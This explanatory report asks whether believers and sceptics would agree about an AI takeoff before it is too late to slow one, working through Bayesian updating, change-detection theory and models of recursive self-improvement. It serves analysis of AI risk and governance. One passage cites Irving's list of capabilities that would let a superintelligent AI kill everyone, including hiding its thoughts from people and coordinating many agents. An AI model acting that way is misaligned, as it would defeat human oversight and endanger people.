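# Whether agreement about an AI takeoff would come too late to slow it

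## What does it mean for agreement about an AI takeoff to come too late?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. It might last weeks or it might last decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff at the fast end, in which AI systems improve AI and so compress years of progress into months or less. That is roughly how Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define the term in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

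AI systems already write code and run experiments inside the companies that build them. As these systems improve, they can do more of this work, which in turn produces better systems. When AI progress speeds up because AI does a growing share of AI research, that is self-acceleration, which many writers call recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The effect can still be weak, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Onset is the time from which self-acceleration sustains itself, whether or not anyone has noticed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, uses a strict version of this condition, in which progress has to keep accelerating while computing power and human labour stay fixed. Without that restriction, a company that bought twice as many chips and then progressed faster would appear to have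 reached self-sustaining acceleration.

Believers and sceptics disagree about whether onset will come at all. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) expects disputes of this kind to go on for too long. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies AI risks, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim that the number is precise, and uses it to convey that several basic debates about the future and safety of AI are still open. He does not expect anyone to settle them "until it's too late to change course", and concludes that people must act while unsure and that the time to pause AI development is now.

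Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see a strong chance that nobody will know when worrisome AI is coming until the international community can no longer do anything about it. They write this in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others, including the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, think that agreement can come in time. Who is right depends a good deal on what "too late" means and on who has to agree about what.

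### How evidence moves a believer and a sceptic

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. How far the evidence should move that probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

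Suppose a believer gives self-acceleration a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a sceptic gives it 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Both then see a research result that they consider four times as likely if self-acceleration is under way as if it is not. The believer moves to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the sceptic to 4 to 99, or about 4%. A second, independent result of the same strength takes the believer to 94% and the sceptic to 14%. The sceptic needs five such results to pass 90%, at odds of 1,024 to 99.

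Over the first two results, the gap between the believer and the sceptic grew from 49 percentage points to 80, although both were reasoning correctly and heading for the same answer. So a widening disagreement does not show that anyone is being stubborn. The believer passed 90% three results before the sceptic. The arithmetic does not determine how often results arrive, so that delay could be nine months if they arrive every three months, or three weeks if they arrive weekly.

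In real disputes, people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed confidential evidence at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, describes similar disagreement across the field. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Differing definitions explain only some of this.

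### The comparison of times

Count time from onset. Let A be the time until believer and sceptic agree. Let L be the action lag, the time between a decision to slow AI development and its taking effect. Let W be the window for slowing, the time during which slowing would still work. Agreement comes too late if

A + L > W.

As a hypothetical example, if people agree nine months after onset and slowing takes four months to arrange, a twelve-month window is one month too short. If the lag were two months instead, the same agreement would be in time. So neither a long argument nor a fast takeoff is enough by itself to make agreement late. The inequality also assumes that somebody decides to slow down on the day people agree. If they bargain for three months first, those months must be added to the left-hand side.

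A and L depend on different abilities. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes the ability to track and forecast risk from the ability to steer and restrain development. A country could forecast well and agree early, yet still have no working means of slowing development. As for A, the research group Forethought expects in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion would leave no time for extended deliberation, because problems would arise much faster than human institutions can normally handle them.

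L also has no single value, because slowing down can mean several things. In an August 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving described a temporary pause of at least a few months, in which a company about to train a very dangerous model would move resources from making AI more capable to making it safer. He also described a treaty under which several countries would slow down together for longer, with inspections and human audits. A treaty like that would presumably take far longer to set up, so agreement about a takeoff could come in time for the pause but too late for the treaty.

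Four dates go into the comparison: onset, first detection, agreement, and the point after which slowing no longer works. People easily run them together.

A takeoff can begin long before it is detected, because companies hold most of the relevant data. METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the delay. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, more than a year after the speed-up began. Many people had already suspected a speed-up, and a speed-up is not the same as the onset of a takeoff. Still, if onset had come in October 2025, a careful outside measurement on this schedule would have used up a twelve-month window by itself. Outsiders still could not check much of the assessment, because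 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Insiders and outsiders can therefore detect a takeoff at different times and agree about it at different times.

The point after which slowing no longer works is harder to place. In the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, wants the AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. In this scenario, an agreement to slow down would be too late if it came after the theft. Better security could delay the theft without slowing AI progress.

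These dates can come in different orders. Agreement can come before onset, which makes A negative and leaves time to spare. Detection can come after the window has closed. If the window closes as soon as an explosion begins, a possibility Chan and colleagues raise, then W is close to zero and people have to agree at least one action lag before onset. They would have to rely on a forecast, with weaker evidence than they could get by waiting.

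### Whose agreement, and about what

Researchers, company leaders, governments and the public will not all change their views on AI at the same time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that agreement from fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down: the heads of the AI companies, possibly some people in China, and the leaders of a couple of countries. If that is right, researchers can keep arguing indefinitely without doing any harm, as long as those few are convinced. But what those few decide also depends on other people. Irving doubts that a slowdown is politically achievable at present, and says that none of the company heads want to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally. Each group also takes a different amount of time to act once it agrees. A chief executive can presumably stop a training run much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

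People even disagree about whether to involve the public. Katja Grace (2026) reports in *Live disagreements with people around me* that some people she talks to think of the public as a wild god that would be risky to wake. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

Agreement about an AI takeoff could refer to at least four separate claims: that AI progress is getting faster, that AI is the cause, that the process will sustain itself, and that it is dangerous. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. From here on, agreement means that both the believer and the sceptic give a high probability, such as 90%, to self-acceleration, which covers only the first two claims.

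Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) instead argues that a self-reinforcing cycle of investment makes recent AI progress look exponential, and that it no longer looks exponential after controlling for the amount of money going in. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training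 compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up, which is evidence against part of wolajacy's account, at least for that company. But money also buys researchers and data, so METR's finding doesn't rule out the investment explanation.

Informed people disagree most about whether the process will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that on current data the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam wrote before METR's assessment came out, and he adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz, writing after it, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Tadepalli ran a model of AI research many times with different plausible inputs, and a software-driven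 explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The most important unknown was how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient, meaning able to do more research with the same computing power. With a result that close to even, two careful people can reach opposite conclusions by estimating that one quantity differently.

Agreement about danger is another separate matter, and it can be partial. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Prominent commentators disagree about the more basic question of how dangerous AI is. In October, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) wrote *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in reply to a letter in which Pinker, a psychologist,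 gave reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

A person can also worry about AI without believing in an explosion. Irving's essay, as summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), names four types of skill that would be enough for a superintelligent AI to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between many AI agents. An AI could acquire all four through ordinary, steady progress. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and calls himself agnostic about an explosion, doubts that the question matters much in practice because AI is already improving so quickly.

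People could agree on all four claims and still disagree about whether to slow down. wolajacy accepts that there is a moderate existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, but opposes a pause because it would probably scare off investors, development would be hard to restart, and never having superintelligence would be worse. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for a very long time is low. Measuring the current speed of AI research would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what happens after a pause. More generally, Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. The date on which everyone accepts self-acceleration is therefore an optimistic choice for A, since the decision to slow down may depend on agreement about something else.

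### Why the disputes might outlast the window

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave experience as one reason for expecting people to stay divided. He finds it striking that AI has come so far and people still disagree massively about whether progress is slow or levelling off. He thinks people may still be "bickering about timelines" when a company trains a superintelligent model, even inside that company.

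This is suggestive, but it is an extrapolation from a period when the evidence was weaker than it is now, and some people have changed their minds quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Three months of debate and of watching AI progress in fields with checkable answers led him to expect it by 2030. One podcaster's change of mind is not a consensus, but it shows that a doubter can be persuaded before the event.

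Irving's other reason is that researchers may be able to settle whether a superintelligent system is safe only by observing one, and by then it may be too late to slow down. Everything they know about how AI systems behave comes from systems that are not superintelligent. Irving expects a shift somewhere past human level, after which behaviour could generalise well or badly, and he sees no strong argument for either. A slower takeoff would not fix this by itself, because the decisive evidence would still arrive last. Irving does allow that current models supply some evidence.

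That seems the better of the two arguments, but it applies much more to agreement about danger than to agreement about self-acceleration. Companies and outside evaluators can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research while it happens, and they have begun to do so. Even if Irving is right that people will not settle the question of danger in time, a believer and a sceptic could still agree about self-acceleration months before it is too late to slow a takeoff.

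## How much evidence does it take to bring a believer and a sceptic together?

How soon a believer and a sceptic agree about self-acceleration depends on how much evidence the sceptic needs and how much arrives each month. Both are easiest to count in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 1% to −4.6, and a probability of 90% to 2.2. Evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which adds the ratio's natural logarithm to the log-odds, in units called nats. Each research result in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 4, so it added ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

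A sceptic who starts at 1% therefore needs

ln 99 + ln 9 ≈ 4.6 + 2.2 = 6.8 nats

to reach 90%. The first 4.6 nats take the sceptic to even odds, and the other 2.2 take them from there to 90%. A believer who starts at 50% needs only the 2.2.

If both read the evidence alike, each nat moves them by the same amount, so the gap of 4.6 nats between them never shrinks. After 6.8 nats the sceptic is at 90% and the believer at 99.9%. Their probabilities are closer only because the evidence has pushed both towards 100%, where there is little room left to differ. The sceptic still sees one chance in ten of a false alarm, while the believer sees about one in 900. If slowing AI development is expensive, that difference could be enough to keep them arguing about whether to do it. A sceptic who wants to be 99% sure before acting needs 9.2 nats.

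The evidence needed to persuade someone grows slowly as their starting probability falls. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs 11.4 nats to reach 90%, and someone who starts at one in a million needs 16. The second person's starting probability is 10,000 times lower than that of the sceptic at 1%, but they need little more than twice the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a low prior only slows how quickly a true hypothesis overtakes its rivals. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence can change.

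### From nats to months

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 guarantees that two people who see the same endless stream of data will come to expect the same future, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. It does not specify how long this will take. According to the philosopher Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), a standard challenge to accounts of induction that rest on convergence, such as Hans Reichenbach's, is that they are too weak to constrain what people infer in the short term.

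John Earman and Clark Glymour, whom Nielsen also discusses, point out that such theorems show only that people who reason this way are certain they will converge, not that they will converge.

Agreement can take a long time even in a very simple case. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates two people watching the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and the optimist on 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, which started at 0.99, is still 0.23. By the lecture's approximation, this difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 tosses. How long agreement takes depends a lot on what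 people have to agree about, and a single claim such as self-acceleration is easier to agree on than every detail of the future.

To get a timetable, one has to know how informative the observations are. Suppose a monthly test comes out positive 80% of the time if self-acceleration is under way and 20% of the time if it is not. A positive result is four times as likely under self-acceleration, so it adds 1.4 nats. A negative result takes away 1.4. If self-acceleration is real, the average month brings

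0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.83 nats.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one observation if the claim is true. Written out, it is

D = Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)],

where p₁(x) is the probability of outcome x if the claim is true and p₀(x) its probability if the claim is false. Dividing 6.8 by 0.83 gives about eight months. Five positive results in a row would have been enough, but the sceptic has to expect some negative ones along the way.

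The expected amounts of evidence from independent observations add up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to answer critics who think that convergence requires an infinitely long run. Once the strength of the evidence is known, one can calculate a limit on how long convergence is likely to take. The calculation is different when one side's theory rules out an outcome completely, because a single such outcome refutes the theory. If each of 19 tests has at least a 10% chance of producing an outcome that a false theory says is impossible, there is at least an 86% chance that one of them will refute it. Few views about AI can be refuted this way. A sceptic typically thinks a sudden speed-up is unlikely, not impossible, so the evidence against that view has to accumulate a few nats at a time.

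Statisticians also estimate the length of a sequential test by dividing the evidence needed by the evidence per observation. In the version Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, an observer keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratios, starting from zero, and stops when it passes an upper limit, accepting the claim, or a lower limit, rejecting it. The average number of observations is roughly the limit divided by D, plus a little because the last observation usually overshoots. A sceptic who waits for 90% is in effect running Wald's test with an upper limit of 6.8.

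### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the claim was either true or false from the start. But a takeoff begins at some unknown date, after years of ordinary progress, so spotting one is a problem of change detection, the same kind engineers face when they monitor a machine for faults.

According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the running total tends to fall before a change, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in the other direction, from the old behaviour to the new, and starts to rise only after the change. Someone who asks whether AI has been accelerating itself since 2020, and adds up all the evidence since then, may therefore need enough new evidence to offset several years of evidence against the idea. E. S. Page's method of 1954 avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. A sceptic would do well to ask whether self-acceleration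 has begun at any time up to now, instead of whether it has been happening since 2020.

No method can make the delay arbitrarily short without raising more false alarms. If an alarm may go off falsely only once in every γ observations on average, the delay after a real change is at least about

ln γ / D

observations, and Page's method comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Gary Lorden with proving this in 1971. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the limit to finding the point where a language model starts making things up. Each token, a word or piece of a word, carries about 3.5 nats, so an alarm that goes off falsely once in 100 tokens needs at least 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Evidence about a takeoff is much weaker and arrives much more slowly.

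By the same formula, since 6.8 nats is the natural logarithm of 891, the sceptic at 1% is about as strict as an alarm that takes monthly readings and goes off falsely once in 891 months, or 74 years. That does not seem too strict for a decision to slow down a major industry.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) also describes a version of the problem in which the observer starts with a prior for when the change will happen. The best rule, which Albert Shiryaev found, is to wait until the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. A threshold of 90% keeps the chance of a false alarm to 10% or less. So if a sceptic who waits for 90% has the right prior and the right model of the evidence, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms would detect the change sooner on average.

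In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of the size of the noise, which is too little to see in a plot of the data. Each observation carries 0.005 nats of evidence, and Shiryaev's rule needs about 500 observations to pass a probability threshold of 80%. In another example, the rise is ten times as large. In simulations of that case, cutting the chance of a false alarm by a factor of 100, from 0.056% to 0.00056%, raises the average delay from 18.6 observations to 27.6.

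In Shiryaev's version, a believer who thinks there is a 5% chance of onset every month gains about 0.05 nats a month simply because time passes. If the evidence is very weak, most of this person's confidence will come from the passage of time, and a sceptic will have no reason to share it.

### A takeoff measured once a month

In these examples, every observation after the change is equally informative. In a takeoff, early observations would be much weaker evidence than late ones, because the speed-up starts small. The following calculation, made for this report with invented inputs, illustrates how much this matters.

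Suppose AI progress t years after onset runs at 1/(1 − t/T) times its normal pace, where T is the length of the takeoff. Simple models with strong feedback produce curves of this shape. The pace is twice normal halfway through the takeoff and four times normal three quarters of the way through, and it grows without limit as t approaches T. No real process could speed up without limit, so T is best understood as the time by which slowing has become hopeless. The window W then equals T.

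Someone measures total progress since onset once a month. Each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 years of ordinary progress, or about eight weeks. By time t the takeoff has produced −T ln(1 − t/T) years' worth of progress, where ordinary progress would have produced t. The difference is the signal:

signal = T[−ln(1 − t/T) − t/T].

If errors are normally distributed, a reading provides signal²/(2 × 0.15²) nats of evidence on average. The table shows the running total from onset, with each month's evidence spread evenly over the month.

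| Length of takeoff | Believer (50%) reaches 90% | Sceptic (1%) reaches 90% | Time left after that | Pace of progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.9 months | 14.6 months | 21 months | 1.7 times normal |
| 1 year | 7.0 months | 8.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 times normal |
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 5.5 months | about two weeks | 11 times normal |

If evidence came only at the end of each month, the sceptic would pass 90% at the fifteenth reading in the three-year takeoff and at the eighth in the one-year takeoff. In the six-month takeoff, they would be at 86% after the fifth reading, and the sixth would arrive just as the takeoff ended.

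The sceptic's date is never far behind the believer's. In the one-year takeoff the sceptic is less than six weeks later, although the believer started with 99 times the odds. Most of the delay in convincing either of them comes from weak early evidence. Three months after onset, the takeoff is only two weeks ahead of ordinary progress, and the measurement error is eight weeks. Halfway through, AI progress is running at twice its normal pace, and the sceptic has moved from 1% to 2.3%. They then reach 90% in less than two and a half months. The sceptic has reasoned in the same way throughout, although to an outsider the sudden change might look like a stubborn person giving in.

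If the action lag is four months, agreement comes with time to spare in the three-year takeoff, about ten days too late in the one-year takeoff, and far too late in the six-month one. With these inputs, agreement never comes in a takeoff shorter than about three and three-quarter months, because the whole takeoff produces less than the 6.8 nats of evidence required.

### Why shorter takeoffs leave a smaller share

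When t is small compared with T, −ln(1 − t/T) − t/T is close to (t/T)²/2, so the signal is about t²/(2T). Squaring it and dividing by 2 × 0.15² gives the value of one reading, which grows with the fourth power of t. Adding up twelve readings a year from onset to time t gives a total of

12t⁵ / (40 × 0.15² × T²) nats.

Setting this equal to N, the number of nats the sceptic needs, and solving for t gives

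t ≈ (40 × 0.15² × T² × N / 12)^(1/5).

So the time to agreement grows as T^(2/5), where T is the length of the takeoff, and as the fifth root of N. Halving the length of a takeoff shortens the time to agreement by only 24%, so the share of the takeoff that has passed before people agree rises by about half. The approximation is decent for the three-year takeoff, where it gives 16.3 months instead of 14.6. For the six-month takeoff it gives eight months, two months after the takeoff ends, because it doesn't account for how steep the curve becomes. The exact figures also show that less of a shorter takeoff remains after agreement. When the sceptic reaches 90%, 59% of the three-year takeoff is left, 30% of the one-year takeoff, and 9% of the six-month takeoff.

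Stronger doubts add little delay because the time it takes to convince a sceptic grows only as the fifth root of the evidence they need. Doubling that evidence makes them only 15% later. In the three-year takeoff, by the exact calculation, a sceptic who starts at one in 10,000 reaches 90% about six weeks after one who starts at 1%. The gap is about three weeks in the one-year takeoff and only eight days in the six-month takeoff, but those eight days are half of the time that was left.

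Improving the measurements helps more than persuading people to start with a higher prior. Halving the error of each reading brings agreement forward by 24%, because the measurement error has the same exponent as T in the formula. Taking twice as many readings brings it forward by 13%.

These dates assume average evidence, but the actual amount varies a good deal by chance. When the expected total is 6.8 nats, the actual total has a standard deviation of 3.7. So in about half of all one-year takeoffs the sceptic would still be below 90% at 8.4 months, and in about one in six they would be below 20%. The chance that the sceptic has been convinced reaches 95% at about nine and a half months, when two and a half months of the takeoff remain.

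The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when onset happened and how long the takeoff will be, but in practice the sceptic knows neither. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, describes a procedure for detecting changes of unknown size that uses, at each point, whichever size fits the data best. When false alarms are very rare, its delay is nearly as short as if the size had been known. A demand for 6.8 nats doesn't make false alarms that rare, so real sceptics would probably lose some more time.

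### When readings are worth less than they seem

The most doubtful assumption is that each month's error is independent of the others. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely with the choice of benchmarks and analysis, and repeating the same analysis every month would repeat its errors. Comparing each reading with the first one removes a constant error. But an error that grows over time, for instance because companies get better at training their models for the tests, can look like acceleration.

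The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating results that depend on each other as one large observation. Suppose all the readings together provide as much evidence as one reading with an error of half a year. The sceptic then reaches 90% only when the takeoff is 1.8 years ahead of ordinary progress. This happens after 27 months in the three-year takeoff, leaving nine months, and after 11.3 months in the one-year takeoff, leaving about three weeks. Measuring every week would not help, because every measurement would share the same error. A second kind of evidence with different errors would help much more.

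The worked example compares a takeoff with ordinary progress, but a sceptic might accept that AI is progressing faster and credit larger budgets or a run of good ideas. Suppose this sceptic expects a steady faster pace, whichever one fits the readings best. A high reading then counts for little in itself, and only the curvature, the fact that progress keeps getting faster, is evidence of a takeoff. For early t, the curvature provides one sixteenth of the evidence in the whole signal, and because of the fifth root, agreement comes about 74% later.

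Over a whole takeoff the effect is somewhat smaller, because the curve bends so sharply near the end. The sceptic reaches 90% after 21 months in the three-year takeoff, with 15 months left, and after 10.5 months in the one-year takeoff, with six weeks left. In the six-month takeoff, only about a day is left. Evidence that bears directly on the cause, such as how much less research gets done when researchers work without AI, would therefore be valuable, because it doesn't require waiting for the curve to bend.

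Finally, people may disagree about what a reading means. If the sceptic gives every reading a tenth of the weight that the believer does, the two need 68 nats of evidence, by the believer's count, to agree. They reach agreement after 21.6 months in the three-year takeoff and less than four weeks before the end of the one-year takeoff. They don't reach it in the six-month takeoff, which yields only 28 nats in total.

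In those cases the sceptic at least moves in the right direction. Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue in a chapter that even this is not guaranteed. If two people differ even slightly in what they rule out completely, an infinite stream of shared evidence can drive them further apart. The result shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common.

Evidence about AI could also push a believer and a sceptic further apart. Suppose a leading company stops publishing its benchmark scores. The believer thinks this is twice as likely if the company has reached self-acceleration than if it hasn't, because it would want to hide it. The sceptic thinks it is half as likely, because a company with spectacular results would want to show them off. The believer's log-odds rise by 0.7 nats and the sceptic's fall by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by 1.4 nats. Both have updated correctly,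 given how they think companies behave, and the gap may well grow again if a second company stops publishing for its own reasons.

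## How long might a takeoff last once it has begun?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how much time they leave people to respond. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments can negotiate treaties, train experts and correct their mistakes. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is long enough to use existing institutions but not to build many new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It may be over before anyone notices anything unusual, and people can only rely on what they prepared beforehand.

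Bostrom thought of the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. As AI systems get better, they add to that effort, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists have since tried to measure which effect is stronger.

### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work the best AI systems can do on a fixed amount of computing power. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The strength of the feedback, r, is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

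Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1.5. A doubling of research effort then produces one and a half doublings of software, and so of the AI workforce. That is more than the next doubling of effort requires, so that doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows too little and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.

Chan and colleagues write the model as

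dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of software, g, is then

g = cA^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if it is smaller. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

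The curve over time follows in one more step. The logarithm of A grows at rate g, so the logarithm of g grows at (λ−β)g, which means that dg/dt = (λ−β)g². The solution is

g = g₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1 / [(λ−β)g₀],

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. This is the curve of the six-month, one-year and three-year takeoffs in the earlier examples. If r is below 1, T is negative and the pace falls. For instance, if software at first doubles every four and a half months, β is about 1 and r is 0.8, the pace drops to half its starting value after two and a half years.

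So r by itself determines only whether progress speeds up. How long the takeoff lasts also depends on the starting pace and on the difference between λ and β.

### Putting numbers on the curve

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, take their values from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI, and their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly as long as a doubling from software progress alone takes today. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now, and software improves as much in five weeks as it currently does in a year.

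With the same numbers, T is 19 months, so the model reaches infinite speed two months after progress reaches ten times its starting pace. By Bostrom's standard this is a moderate takeoff, though most of the change comes near the end. If people had the monthly readings from the earlier example, a sceptic whose confidence started at 1% would reach 90% after 10.7 months. By then AI would be progressing 2.3 times as fast as at the start, and a little over eight months would remain before T.

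The length of a takeoff is very sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at four and a half months. The lowest value of r is a central estimate from Tadepalli's work.

| r | Pace has doubled after | Pace is ten times higher after | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 3.9 years | 7.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 (average) | 9.5 months | 17 months | 19 months |
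| 1.9 | 5 months | 9 months | 10 months |

The estimates of r are too uncertain to choose between these rows, or even to be sure that r is above 1. The 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield.

An average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1, on the grounds that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, research reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17.

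Chan and colleagues list several further reasons for caution. The estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research labour by counting authors on published papers. Economists have tested equations like these only against growth of a few percent a year, and the equations may fail at much higher rates. And r must drop below 1 eventually, because AI will run into physical limits. For the tenfold pace, r has to stay high while software improves by a factor of more than 300.

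They measure from the point when AI can do all AI research, and they assume that software is still improving at today's pace then, though it could well be improving faster. By their estimate, OpenAI can already generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. An AI system that was as good as an expert and cost the same to run as today's systems would therefore give the company the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ now. They consider anything from 2 million to 200 million possible.

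The length of the takeoff, T, is inversely proportional to the starting pace of software improvement. If software were already improving twice as fast at the start, the takeoff would last nine and a half months instead of 19.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Chan and colleagues treat AI research as one kind of work. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides it into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then improve by becoming more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of the tasks, or by becoming more efficient at the tasks it can already do.

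If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow. An explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Each has its own r, and the lower one determines what happens.

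Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown at a rate of 0.92 a year and the research workforce almost as fast, at 0.86. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

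Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulations but warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

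Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, however gradual. In Chan and colleagues' equation, an r of 1.07 means the pace of AI progress takes almost four years to double. So someone could accept Tadepalli's central estimate, believe that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration, and still expect to have years to slow it down.

The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out AI systems with much better judgement than people about which research to pursue, which could make one more likely.

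### Why progress can't speed up forever

The equations treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers train a system, use it to design a better one, and train that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that AI can reach infinite capability in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If there is a minimum generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so the total improvement is finite too, however large the finite improvement in each round.

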